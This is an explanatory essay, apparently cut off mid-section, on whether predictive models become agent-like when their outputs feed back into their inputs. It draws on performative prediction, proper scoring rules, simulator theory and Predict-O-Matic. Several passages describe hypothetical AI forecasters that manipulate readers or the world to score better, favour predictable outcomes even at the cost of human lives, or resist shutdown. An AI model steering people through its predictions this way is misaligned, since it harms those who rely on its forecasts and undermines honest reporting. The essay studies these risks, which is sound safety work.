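# Whether predictive models become agent-like when their outputs feed back into their inputs

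## Predictors, feedback loops and what counts as agent-like

A predictive model assigns probabilities to data it has not yet seen. A weather model might give a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, and a language model gives every word it knows some probability of coming next in a text. Predicting something does not require causing it, but a model's outputs can still have effects. People act on forecasts, software runs code that a language model wrote, and text from one model ends up on web pages that developers later use to train another. In a closed loop, a model's outputs affect its later inputs or its training data. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how this changes a predictor. Some argue that it turns the predictor into a system that pushes the world towards its own predictions. Others reply that this depends on how developers train the model, and that the loop alone changes much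 less.

The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Unstable" can describe how a feedback loop behaves or what happens to a design over time, and people have used "agent" for everything from thermostats to humans.

### What training rewards

A predictor, in the strict sense, is a model that developers train only to assign accurate probabilities. The usual yardstick is log loss. If the model gave probability p to the thing that then happened, its loss is −log p. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69, 0.01 costs 4.6, and a flat zero costs infinitely much. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities q, the average loss from reporting p is

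L(p, q) = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

and this has its one minimum at p = q. Suppose that "mat" follows "the cat sat on the" 70 per cent of the time. A model that reports 70 per cent pays 0.611 on average. Reporting 90 per cent costs 0.765, because the occasional surprise is so expensive, and a cautious 50 per cent costs 0.693. Neither overclaiming nor hedging pays.

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Many rules qualify, but *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) explains that language models use the logarithmic one because it is the only one that depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. The others require the whole distribution, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. This all assumes that the report does not affect q. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with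 proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it does, in which case honest reporting can fail to maximize the expected score.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and builds the probability of a whole text out of conditional ones:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, a model's output at one position never changes its input at the next. The model receives the opening of a real text and is scored on the probability it gave to the real next token. For the sentence "The answer is a question", it must predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on to the end. Even if it puts nearly all its probability on a wrong word, the next prediction starts from the right one.

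To generate text from a predictor, a program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the context, and requests the next prediction. Repeating these steps produces a rollout. If every conditional probability were exactly right, the product formula above implies that rollouts would have the same statistics as the original texts. Real models' probabilities are not exactly right, and during a rollout the context includes tokens generated by the model itself, which does not happen in pre-training.

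The example sentence comes from a researcher who writes as Janus, whose *Simulators* (2022) proposed a way of thinking about rollouts that has shaped much of the later argument. *Simulators* compares the trained network to a law of physics, and the characters and events in the text to the things that move according to that law. Janus calls the network a simulator and the things it produces simulacra. A character's mistake need not reveal a limit of the network, just as a student's failed exam does not reveal a limit of the physical laws that governed the pen. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in explaining the idea, retells the story of a user who got a poor answer from the model, then got a good one by asking how a very clever AI would answer the same question. The network was continuing a text both times, and only the text had changed.

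Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a similar picture, in which a language model predicts what a "camera" will show, meaning the whole procedure that collects and filters text from the internet. They present this as one hypothesis among several. A network with low log loss might also be a loose bundle of heuristics, an agent that minimises its own loss, or an agent that maximises predictive accuracy over the long run. Knowing only that developers trained a network on prediction is not enough to predict how it will behave away from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues are also unsure whether the picture still holds after the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers often apply after pre-training. Arguments about predictors therefore apply most directly to the pre-trained network, and only with some care to a finished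 chatbot.

### Four loops, from fastest to slowest

The quickest loop is the token loop, in which each sampled token joins the context for the next one, often many times a second, while the model's weights, set in training, stay fixed. The model gets back exactly what it produced, before anything outside it can respond. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) asked Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems of humans and AIs, why this did not already count as closing the loop. Kulveit conceded that it more or less does while the model runs. But he said that by default nothing in the run affects how developers update the model, and that its deeper picture of cause and effect comes from pre-training, where the loop was missing. He also guessed that a long enough context might make a model better at acting.

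In the interaction loop, something outside the model responds to its output. For example, a user answers the model's question, or a computer runs its code and returns an error message. A turn takes seconds, or days if a person has to try the model's advice first. The weights again stay fixed, but unlike in the token loop, the context now includes information about the effects of earlier outputs.

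A live-updating loop also trains the model on its interactions as they happen, so the weights change while the loop runs. An output on Monday can influence what users write on Tuesday, and training on that text can change the weights that produce Wednesday's output. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, expected strong practical pressure to build such systems because a model that learns continuously adapts faster to new information.

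The retraining loop is the slowest. Text from one version of a model gets onto the web or influences how people phrase things, and developers train a later version on the result months or years afterwards. The old version's weights don't change, but its outputs help shape the new version's. Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a network that finds a very good way to explain a mathematical formula. Users repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and the next training run rewards the same computation because the text it predicts has become more common. As a sign that model text does feed into later training, Kulveit noted a year later that many language models from other companies said they were ChatGPT when asked what they were. This is decent evidence of leakage from one generation to the next, but it is not evidence that any model produced text for the sake of its effect on a successor.

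Kulveit and Hadshar note that a closed loop is a feature of the world around a model, not of the model itself. The same weights can run in a token loop on one computer and in an interaction loop on another.

### The claim in dispute

Kulveit and Hadshar's April 2023 post borrows from active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience. The theory holds that a brain can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its senses by revising the predictions or by moving the body so that the senses come to match them. Among systems that reduce prediction error in either way, pure predictors are those that only revise their predictions. Kulveit and Hadshar write that pure generative models "form a somewhat unstable subspace of active inference systems", and that simulators tend to leave this subspace once their outputs feed back into their inputs.

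Their condition for leaving has two parts. The simulation's inputs must influence its outputs, and the loop must be closed, so that outputs also affect later inputs. Every language model meets the first part, since prompts affect completions, so the second determines whether a model meets the condition. They labelled their expectations about what follows "speculative".

It is unclear how agent-like the model becomes. According to the 2023 post, the process doesn't require the model to have intentions or goals in the usual human sense, and a footnote adds that a utility-maximising agent may be a poor description of the result. In a 2024 conversation with Filan, Kulveit made the stronger claim that the more information flows round the loop, the closer the system gets to basically being an agent. A reader could accept the post's account without accepting this stronger claim.

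A feedback loop is dynamically unstable if small disturbances grow as they go round it. If each trip multiplies a deviation by 1.1, the deviation is about 117 times its original size after fifty trips, whereas at 0.9 per trip only about half a per cent of it remains. Instability does not require planning. A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker howls because the loop amplifies small sounds on each trip.

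A predictor is structurally unstable if training or selection inside a closed loop turns it into a system that produces some outputs because of their effect on the data, and so is no longer a pure predictor. Kulveit and Hadshar's claim is about structural instability. They also recommend treating the predictor and its feedback loop together as a dynamical system, which makes it easy to confuse the two senses of instability.

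It is a mistake to infer structural change in a predictor from instability in its outputs, since either can occur without the other. A rollout can drift from its starting point until it is nonsense while the model's weights stay fixed. Conversely, live updating could come to favour outputs that keep users asking predictable questions. The structural change would then be complete, but the loop would be more stable than before because the system would be damping the surprises that used to disturb it. The stability of the loop is therefore poor evidence of whether a predictor has become an agent.

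The four loops also differ in the kinds of instability they allow. Any of them can be dynamically unstable, but structural change through training can't happen in the token loop or the interaction loop, because their weights don't change. Selection can still happen in those two loops when people keep the prompts and tools that gave good results and drop the others. Over time, this can shape a system as surely as training does.

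### Two ways to say what an agent is

The best-known account of what counts as an agent is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer taking this stance assumes that a system is rational, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on them. For practical purposes, the system is an agent if this method predicts its behavior well. For example, saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen is more useful for predicting its moves than describing its circuits.

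Language models pass this test too easily. Readers predict the next line of a dialogue by asking what the speaker wants, and this works whether the goal belongs to the network, a fictional character, or the people who wrote the training data.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same idea, that an agent's outputs are moved by reasons, and turns it into an experimental test. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe reduces the flow optimally, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

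In their worked example, a mouse stands between two squares and can head left or right, but the ground is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left with probability 0.30. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the right only one time in ten, these figures swap, and the mouse starts heading left once it has learned about the change over repeated trials. The same happens if the cheese's probabilities stay the same but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A second check is to cut the link between the mouse's choice and everything the choice affects. The mouse's rule for choosing should then stop responding to where the cheese is. If the rule still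 changes, something other than the consequences is driving it.

On a natural reading, this definition makes every trained predictor an agent of a thin sort, provided the system includes the process that trains it. A weather model's forecasts change if the climate changes and the model is retrained, and training would no longer adjust them if they stopped affecting the score. The forecast therefore counts as a decision, and the score as its objective. But the forecast affects its score only through a comparison with the rain, and has no effect on the rain itself. The dispute about loops concerns effects on later inputs. To test for these, an experimenter has to leave the scoring alone, block the outputs from influencing the weather (or the readers, or the web), and see whether training then yields a different model.

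The guarantees that Kenton and colleagues prove depend on strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set any mechanism to any function. These assumptions probably can't be met for a model trained on the web. The definition is still useful for deciding which experiments to run.

### Three grades of agent-likeness

Cases can fall between the rock and the mouse, and when people call a predictor with a feedback loop agent-like, they usually mean one of three grades of agency.

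*Regulation* means that the looped system brings some quantity back to a value after a disturbance. To find it, push the system and watch.

*Steering* means producing outputs because of their effects on later inputs. Here "because" means that a designer, a training process or a round of selection favoured those outputs for those effects. Watching the system run may not reveal this, so one has to look at how the system was designed, trained or selected.

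*Adaptive steering* means steering by a system that would change its outputs if their effects changed. This is Kenton and colleagues' definition, limited to effects on later inputs. It is the strongest sense of "agent-like" needed in the dispute.

| System | Regulation | Steering | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat wired to a heater | yes | yes, by design | no |
| Weather forecaster | no | no | no |
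| Bank-run forecaster trained on old records | depends on its readers | no | no |
| Bank-run forecaster kept on for its good record | depends on its readers | yes, by selection | no |
| Bank-run forecaster that computes its own influence | depends on its readers | yes | yes |
| Language model that returns to its topic | partly | not shown | not shown |

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt when its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat would not. If its heater were replaced with a machine that cools, it would still switch the machine on in a cold room and make the room colder. The thermostat together with its designers does adapt, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces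 generally does not, because it is no longer being updated.

In the live-updating and retraining loops, the system to test includes the training process, and that system could steer adaptively even if no single frozen version of the model does. In the token and interaction loops, the system to test is the frozen model alone. It may still be able to adapt, because language models pick up patterns from their context without any change to their weights. For example, a model that reads in its context that the heater now cools may well produce a different instruction.

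A weather forecaster is the baseline. Its forecasts may lead people to buy umbrellas, but they do not change the weather, so they do not feed back into what it predicts.

In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI's probability that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the figure to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the forecast affects its own outcome, and more than one forecast may come true. If the forecaster learned from old records and its method takes no account of its readers, it influences the outcome without steering it. The newspaper might instead try several forecasters and keep the one with the lowest log loss. A forecaster that habitually reports 2 per cent calms readers, the banks survive, and its average loss is 0.02, while one that reports 50 per cent has a loss of 0.69 whatever happens. The newspaper therefore ends up with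 a forecaster that gives the figures it does partly because of their effect on depositors, although nothing in it represents depositors. By contrast, the forecaster that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse can calculate how each possible figure would shift the outcome, and it reports the one that scores best with that shift included. If its input shows that readers have become more nervous, its report will change. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, concludes that strictly proper scoring rules, which make honesty the best policy for a forecaster without influence, can reward one with influence for manipulating the world.

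These three forecasters could publish the same figure on the same morning. We could tell them apart only by examining their histories or by testing what each would have published in different circumstances.

The last case in the table comes from Tschantz's comment on Kulveit and Hadshar's post. Tschantz imagined a language model trained on histories of human tool use, and an outside process that occasionally inserts random, improbable words into its text. The model's continuation will tend to drift back towards a plausible history of tools. Tschantz described this as an action-perception loop in which the model acts to bring about the sequences it assigns high probability.

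That is a fair description of regulation. The topic is the regulated quantity, the stray words are the disturbance, and the text returns to its topic. But human writers also return to their subject after an interruption, so a model that predicts human writing will too. Training rewarded the model for matching each token to the corpus, regardless of whether that token made later ones easier to predict. The regulation is also only partial. Tschantz adds that if the inserted words keep relating to bronze, the model will move on to the Bronze Age. A thermostat keeps its target temperature however often somebody opens the window, but the language model changes topic because it uses the inserted words as evidence of what kind of text it is predicting.

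A further experiment could insert a burst of random words each time the model returns to the topic, and none while it stays off the topic. A plain predictor would probably keep returning, because such texts usually continue that way. A system that adapts its outputs to make its inputs more predictable would learn to stay away. However, a plain predictor might also stay away if it recognised the pattern in its context and predicted accordingly, and this explanation would not be trivial to rule out.

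### Imitating an agent

Language models produce text in which characters pursue goals. In an example from Janus, a prompt casts the model as a smuggler with a dangerous cargo, and the continuation works out whom to contact, whom to bribe and how to get the visa. On the simulator view, the smuggler is the one planning, and the network would just as readily continue the customs officer's story, or have the smuggler fail because stories about overconfident villains tend to end that way.

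If the network itself, rather than a character it simulates, valued correct prediction for its own sake, Janus would expect it to make text easier to predict when it had the chance, seek to become better at predicting, and resist being shut down. Janus regarded all three as unlikely in a network that pre-training had never rewarded for the consequences of its outputs. Varying the prompt could help distinguish the predictor's goals from a character's. The smuggler's goal disappears when the prompt no longer calls for the smuggler, whereas a predictor's own tendency to make later inputs more predictable should persist under every character, including those who love chaos.

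A model that only imitates an agent can still cause harm. Suppose the model writes the smuggler's plans, and software carries them out in the real world and returns the results to the model. If a route turns out to be closed, the continuation will contain another route, because such a character would try one next. The model, prompt and software together then pass the test for adaptive steering, even though the model's weights never change. Hubinger and colleagues include this exception in their account, which holds that a pure predictor will never take drastic action to make its own predictions easier unless it is predicting an agent that would.

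When a language model books flights and fixes software through tools, its agency comes from the training text and the prompt, and the loop only gives the model something to act on. Such a model is therefore weak evidence that closing a loop turns predictors into agents, because it would behave the same way even if Kulveit and Hadshar were wrong about structural instability. Evidence for the claim would have to come from steering that neither the prompt nor the training text explains.

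That line is harder to draw when AI systems have helped to write the training corpus. Hubinger and colleagues worry about models that predict the output of other AI systems without anyone knowing it. If some of those systems steer their readers towards predictable replies, a later model that imitates them faithfully would do the same under many different prompts, and the prompt test would wrongly classify the imitation as genuine steering.

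## Predictions that change what they predict

An opinion poll published a week before an election can change the vote. Some people like to back a winner, and others stay at home once the result looks settled. Because publishing a figure can change the opinion it measures, a pollster needs one that will still be right after everybody has read it, and it isn't obvious that such a figure exists.

Social scientists debated this problem long before language models existed. After the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, they still didn't know whether anyone could predict social events both publicly and correctly. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about market prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, argued that a correct public prediction exists under mild conditions. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory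 of social predictions*, expresses their argument as p = R(P), where P is the published prediction, p is the value that results, and R describes how the public reacts. The forecaster needs a P for which R(P) = P.

### When an accurate prediction exists

Oesterheld and colleagues use the same construction for probabilities. Let p be the published probability of an event, and f(p) the event's actual probability once people have read p. The function f depends on who reads the forecast, who believes it, and what they do next. If nobody reacts, f is constant. A prediction with f(p) = p is a fixed point, meaning it is accurate once its own influence is counted.

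For an event that either happens or doesn't, f can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the published probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. Fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve can't be below the diagonal at p = 0 or above it at p = 1, so a curve without jumps must meet it somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to any finite number of outcomes.

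The condition about jumps matters because without it there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a bank supervisor steps in whenever the published probability of a bank run reaches 50 per cent, and that this cuts the true probability from 80 per cent to 10 per cent. Every forecast is then wrong, because the true probability is 10 per cent after any forecast of 50 per cent or more and 80 per cent after any lower one. A newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the resulting probability would alternate between 80 and 10 per cent forever.

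There may also be several fixed points. By Banach's theorem, there is exactly one if any change in the forecast changes the resulting probability by at most a fixed fraction, less than one, of that change.

Palacio-Vera objects that a correct P may exist without anyone ever learning it, because to find it a forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe her. His own model separates "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, from "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even where a correct private one isn't, because the announcement gives people something to coordinate on.

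An accurate forecast can also be harmful. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on the subject, contrasts two hospital models. When one flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, staff follow up and the patient stays well, so the forecast turns out wrong. The other predicts death. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient it gives a high chance of dying, and when the patient dies, the records would show that the model was right.

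### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues give the newspaper's bank-run forecast a formula. If it publishes a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper could publish any of these and be right.

Now suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks. Each month it publishes one forecast for all of them, then uses the share that had runs as the next month's forecast. With enough banks, that share will be close to f(p), so the forecasts follow the sequence p, f(p), f(f(p)) and so on. If the newspaper starts at 0.55, it publishes about 0.54 the next month, 0.22 after ten months and 0.10 after fifteen. If it starts at 0.65, it reaches 0.83 after ten months and ends up at 0.9.

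The slope of f at a fixed point determines whether small errors near that point shrink or grow. A slope of 0.4 shrinks a small error to 40 per cent of its size each month, while a slope of 1.225 makes it 22.5 per cent larger. Control theorists call this slope the loop gain.

| Fixed point | Slope of f | Effect of monthly refitting on a small error | Quadratic score if reported |
|---|---|---|---|
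| 0.1 | 0.4 | shrinks | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | grows | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | shrinks | 0.82 |

This system is dynamically unstable, but nothing steers it. Each month the newspaper publishes last month's frequency as its forecast, and it never chooses a figure for its effect on depositors. Forecasts near 0.6 still move away from it, and whole banking systems move with them. Whether depositors end up calm or runs become constant depends on the starting forecast.

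### Stable predictions and optimal ones

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name of performative prediction. Their version concerns a whole model, with parameters θ, whose deployment changes the data it meets from the old distribution to a new one, D(θ). The quantity of interest, performative risk, is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

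PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

They distinguished two goals for such a model. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss on the data it has produced, with those data held fixed, so retraining on them would not change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the lowest loss when each possible model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

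Oesterheld and colleagues apply both notions to forecasts. Let f(p) be the true probabilities that result from reporting p, and let S(p, q) be the average score for reporting p when the true probabilities are q. A prediction p is stable if no other report would score better against f(p). Under a strictly proper score, the best report for any q is q itself, so the stable predictions are exactly the fixed points of f. An optimal prediction maximises S(p, f(p)), and it need not be a fixed point because p also affects the true probabilities.

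The quadratic score makes it easy to see why. It pays twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. With a little algebra, its average value becomes

S(p, q) = Σ qᵢ² − Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The first sum measures how predictable the world is. With two outcomes, it is 1 when one of them is certain and 0.5 for a coin flip. The second sum is the forecaster's error. An ordinary forecaster can't change the first sum, so she can only reduce her error, which makes her honest. A forecaster whose predictions influence the outcome can accept some error in exchange for making the world more predictable.

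With a mild influence, such as f(p) = 0.6 + 0.25(p − 0.6), moving the forecast by four points moves the true probability by one, and the only fixed point is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the forecaster reports 0.65 instead, the true probability rises to 0.6125. The expected score gains 0.0053 because the outcome is slightly more predictable and loses 0.0028 because the forecast is slightly wrong. The total is 0.5225, the highest possible.

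The gain is tiny, and a forecaster could easily miss it, but the argument behind it is general. Close to an honest report, the penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a small enough exaggeration improves the expected score. For a straight-line f, the best report overshoots the resulting probability by the slope times the report's distance from 0.5, until the report reaches 0 or 1. With the fixed point still at 0.6, a slope of 0.4 makes 0.8 the best report, although the event then has a probability of only 0.68. Above a slope of about 0.44 the best report is 1, so at a slope of 0.5 the forecaster reports certainty about an event that has a probability of 0.8.

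The model's steering adapts to its readers. If they stop reacting to the forecast, its best report returns to 0.6. If they start reacting against the forecast, so that the slope becomes −0.25, its best report falls to about 0.583, because a lower forecast now makes the event more likely.

The same forecaster behaves worse in the bank run. The two honest reports, 0.1 and 0.9, both score 0.82, so even an honest forecaster has no incentive to prefer calm to panic. If dishonest reports are allowed, the forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which raises the true probability to 0.946 and the score to 0.892. Log loss never rewards false certainty, so the best report under it is less extreme, at about 0.97, but the true probability is still about 0.94.

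A forecaster in a feedback loop can make the world less predictable, although people sometimes describe all such forecasters as pushing it towards predictability. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). The only fixed point is 0.5 and the slope is below 1, so a newspaper that refits every month will converge to 0.5 whatever it published first. The event is then a coin flip, the least predictable result possible. A forecaster that optimises S(p, f(p)) instead publishes a probability of 0 or 1, which makes the event's actual probability 0.1 or 0.9. Both procedures have the same readers and use the same score, but only the second is rewarded for making the world easier to predict.

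The supplementary material to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference between fixed points and optimal predictions as one of timing in a game. One player picks the forecast p, and the other picks q and does best when q equals f(p). If they move at the same time, neither can exploit the other's reaction, and the equilibria are the fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and knows that q will follow, it picks the optimal prediction. The dispute about agency depends heavily on the separate question of which training procedures put a model in the first mover's position.

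### How far the best-scoring forecast strays

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these examples don't depend on a particular choice of strictly proper scoring rule. For every such rule, and every fixed point that gives no outcome a probability of zero or one, they construct an audience for which that fixed point is the only accurate prediction but some other report scores higher. This happens even though the audience's response has a slope below 1, meaning that a change in the forecast produces a smaller change in the outcome's probability.

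The proof first assumes an audience so credulous that any probability the forecaster announces becomes the true one, f(p) = p. Every prediction is then accurate, but strictly proper scores are higher for some accurate predictions than for others, so some p′ scores higher than the chosen fixed point p\*. The proof then assumes a slightly less credulous audience, so that the true probability is always a little closer to p\* than the announced one. Only p\* is still accurate, but if the pull towards it is weak enough, the score of p′ barely changes and remains higher than that of p\*.

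A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. For an f drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, with probability 1 no optimal prediction short of certainty is a fixed point. Such a prediction could be both optimal and a fixed point only if exaggerating it slightly had exactly zero benefit, which almost never happens for a random f.

The size of the distortion depends on how sensitive the audience is to the forecast. For two outcomes, the optimal report misses the resulting probability by at most half the largest slope of f under the quadratic score, and by at most about 0.22 times that slope under log loss. A forecaster with little influence on its readers will therefore be nearly honest. But a small miss doesn't guarantee that the report is near the fixed point. As the slope approaches 1, the optimal report can be at the opposite end of the scale from the only accurate prediction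 and still miss by very little, because the report has pulled the resulting probability close to itself.

When there are only two outcomes, a different scoring rule can fix this problem, at least in theory. Oesterheld and colleagues give an exponential scoring rule that makes the optimal report as accurate as one likes, provided that the audience's sensitivity to the report has a known limit. However, the stakes under this rule vary enormously. It might pay millions for accurately reporting a probability near two thirds but only a few cents for one near a half, and a further theorem shows that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can fix the problem. For any rule, there is some audience that makes the optimal report wrong, and when the report's influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to that influence. The result for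 three or more outcomes is the relevant one for language models, since they choose among tens of thousands of tokens.

They also simulated cases with five outcomes, again under the quadratic score. They drew 1,000 random linear maps f, computed the optimal report for each, and dropped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, about the same as overstating one outcome by seven percentage points and understating another by seven. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138. The distance correlated with how sensitive f was (0.31) and more strongly with how lopsided the accurate prediction was (0.41).

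These figures come from randomly generated audiences and a forecaster that knows f perfectly. They show that the distortion is not limited to hand-picked examples. They provide little evidence about any actual newspaper or chatbot, because nobody has measured f for one.

The same paper lists arrangements that avoid the problem. One is refitting, as the newspaper does every month. Refitting converges to the fixed point whenever f is damping everywhere. A prediction market made up of small traders also ends up near a fixed point, because no trader can move the price enough to profit from the effect on the outcome.

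### Choosing among prophecies

In the bank run, accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the model predicts 0.1 or 0.9, so something else must. This is a central problem in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a forecasting machine built to be as accurate as possible, which the AI safety researcher Abram Demski posted in October 2019. A later post, *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, lists some of the ways the machine goes wrong: stocks rise or fall because it predicted they would, many people vote according to its predictions, and it nudges the world towards being easier to predict.

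Demski described the problem more precisely in comments on John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply published the same month as the story. A system that explicitly looks for predictions that will be true once made, called fixed points, will often find several, and something has to select one, even if only at random. Whatever makes that selection can influence the world. A system that doesn't look for fixed points lacks this means of influence, but it still has to output something. It may drift into a self-fulfilling prediction, or it may keep contradicting itself indefinitely, as the newspaper with the bank supervisor did.

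Demski's example of drift is a person who keeps asking a machine what she will do next, and who often does what it predicts if she can see how. The first predictions make her behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns this regularity and predicts it, which makes her more regular still. He concluded that the person and the machine together carry out an optimisation, although the learning algorithm never searches for fixed points.

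That seems right as a description of the pair, but it doesn't yet mean the machine is steering. Her habits settle for the same reason that the bank forecasts moved to 0.1 or 0.9, and a machine that only refits would follow her just as readily into a pattern that was harder to predict. Demski described a case where the distinction is less clear. If the machine learns to anticipate the drift, it will jump ahead to where the drift was going, and part of the search then takes place inside the predictor.

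Some people have proposed deliberately choosing predictions that bring about good outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak report a dispute over this in work on social prediction, where one camp wants to use a forecast's influence for good and the other wants to model the influence and correct for it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds both approaches unsatisfactory, since the first lets values shape models in ways that undermine the models' credibility and the second may give up real benefits. Hubinger and colleagues also object to the first approach, arguing that if developers could specify which outcomes are desirable and reward the predictions that produce them, they would be building an agent.

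### Does the predictor have to know about itself?

All of this seems to require a predictor that recognises itself in the world it models. In his first post, Maxwell suggested that a predictor wouldn't do this by default. It might know that a box on somebody's desk makes good predictions, but treat that box like any other object. He also argued that the predictor can't take its answer into account while it is still working the answer out. Demski replied that it might have a good guess at what the answer will be.

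Hubinger doubted the default. He argued in the comments that training favours simple models, and that a model whose data describe it closely would be simpler if it used the same machinery to predict and to represent itself. Maxwell answered that most training data aren't about the model. That was fair in 2019, but it becomes less so each year as people write about language models on the web.

A few weeks later, Maxwell weakened his own position in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), which describes three routes to a fixed point that don't require self-recognition.

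One way a machine with no concept of itself could predict a self-fulfilling prophecy is by believing in superpredictors. Suppose that machine A believes that machine B is always right, without knowing why, and that A makes forecasts by drafting a story of the future and revising it until it is consistent. In the draft, B predicts a 55 per cent chance of a bank run, but readers' reaction to that prediction would make the true chance 54 per cent. Because A believes B is always right, it changes B's prediction to 54, which changes the reaction again, and so on until the prediction reaches 10 per cent and fulfils itself.

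Another involves nested simulation, in which a predictor models a predictor that models a predictor, until the computation fails at some deep layer and returns an arbitrary guess. Each layer above then predicts the world that would follow from the forecast of the layer below, which applies f once. With the bank-run map, a guess of 0.55 would become a forecast of about 0.10 after fifteen layers.

The remaining route is repeated use, in which operators keep asking the same question and the machine uses its last published answer as an input each time. Two machines could form the same feedback loop if each used the other's forecasts, even if neither had any information about itself.

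In reply to a reader, Maxwell conceded that the first route isn't certain, because fixing one part of the story may make another part worse. Still, stories in which the trusted predictor is right are among the most plausible, and a good search will tend to find them.

None of the three routes involves choosing a prediction for its effects. All three are versions of the monthly refitting, with some of the rounds happening inside the machine. Maxwell's argument therefore shows that self-fulfilling predictions require less than people supposed, which also makes them weaker evidence of agency.

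Hubinger and colleagues consider how a language model trained on historical text would behave in such a situation. Its predictions never influenced that text, so training didn't reward it for accounting for its influence. But the text also contains no cases in which its predictions should have had an effect and didn't, so training didn't teach it to ignore its influence either. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it generalises. It might cut off the recursion at some depth and fall back on a rough guess, or it might solve for a fixed point. If it solves for a fixed point, even a model that optimises only its answer to the present question has an incentive to pick an outcome that its own prediction makes nearly inevitable.

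Their example is a model that forecasts share prices for people who trade on its forecasts. It predicts a fall, its users sell, and the price falls. People can't be relied on to refuse to bring about a bad forecast, because each shareholder does better by selling, whatever they would prefer as a group. Where people can refuse, the predictions that still come true are the ones that look good to their readers, and humans are poor judges of complicated futures. Hubinger and colleagues also fear that favouring predictable outcomes could lead a model to cause human deaths, since living humans are harder to predict than dead ones. This worry applies to a model that optimises through its influence, but not to one that merely iterates towards a fixed point, which doesn't favour predictable outcomes, as the coin-flip example shows.

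The obvious remedy, which Maxwell also suggested, is to ask what would happen if everyone ignored the answer. This replaces f with a flat line. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a world in which people ignore a powerful predictor is strange, and that a model asked to imagine it may infer a sinister reason for their behavior. They prefer to have people commit in advance to ignoring the answer in cases selected by a random number generator, and then to ask about those cases. But other AI systems may try to guess what the model would have answered and act on the guess, so the answer could still affect the outcome. They therefore conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems.

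## Whether training rewards a predictor for changing its data

The forecaster that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse exaggerates because it accounts for its own influence when choosing what to report. Training will produce such a forecaster only if that influence affects the training process. In ordinary pre-training it doesn't, but developers can change this in several ways, sometimes unintentionally.

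Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight of a network in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the model's outputs affect its data, the average loss depends on the weights θ in two ways, so its gradient has two terms:

∇E[ℓ(z; θ)] = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log D(z; θ)]

As in performative risk, ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a piece of data z, and D(z; θ) is the probability of z when a model with weights θ is in use. The first term can be called the fitting term, because following it changes the model to suit the data. Following the second, the steering term, changes the data by making high-loss data rarer.

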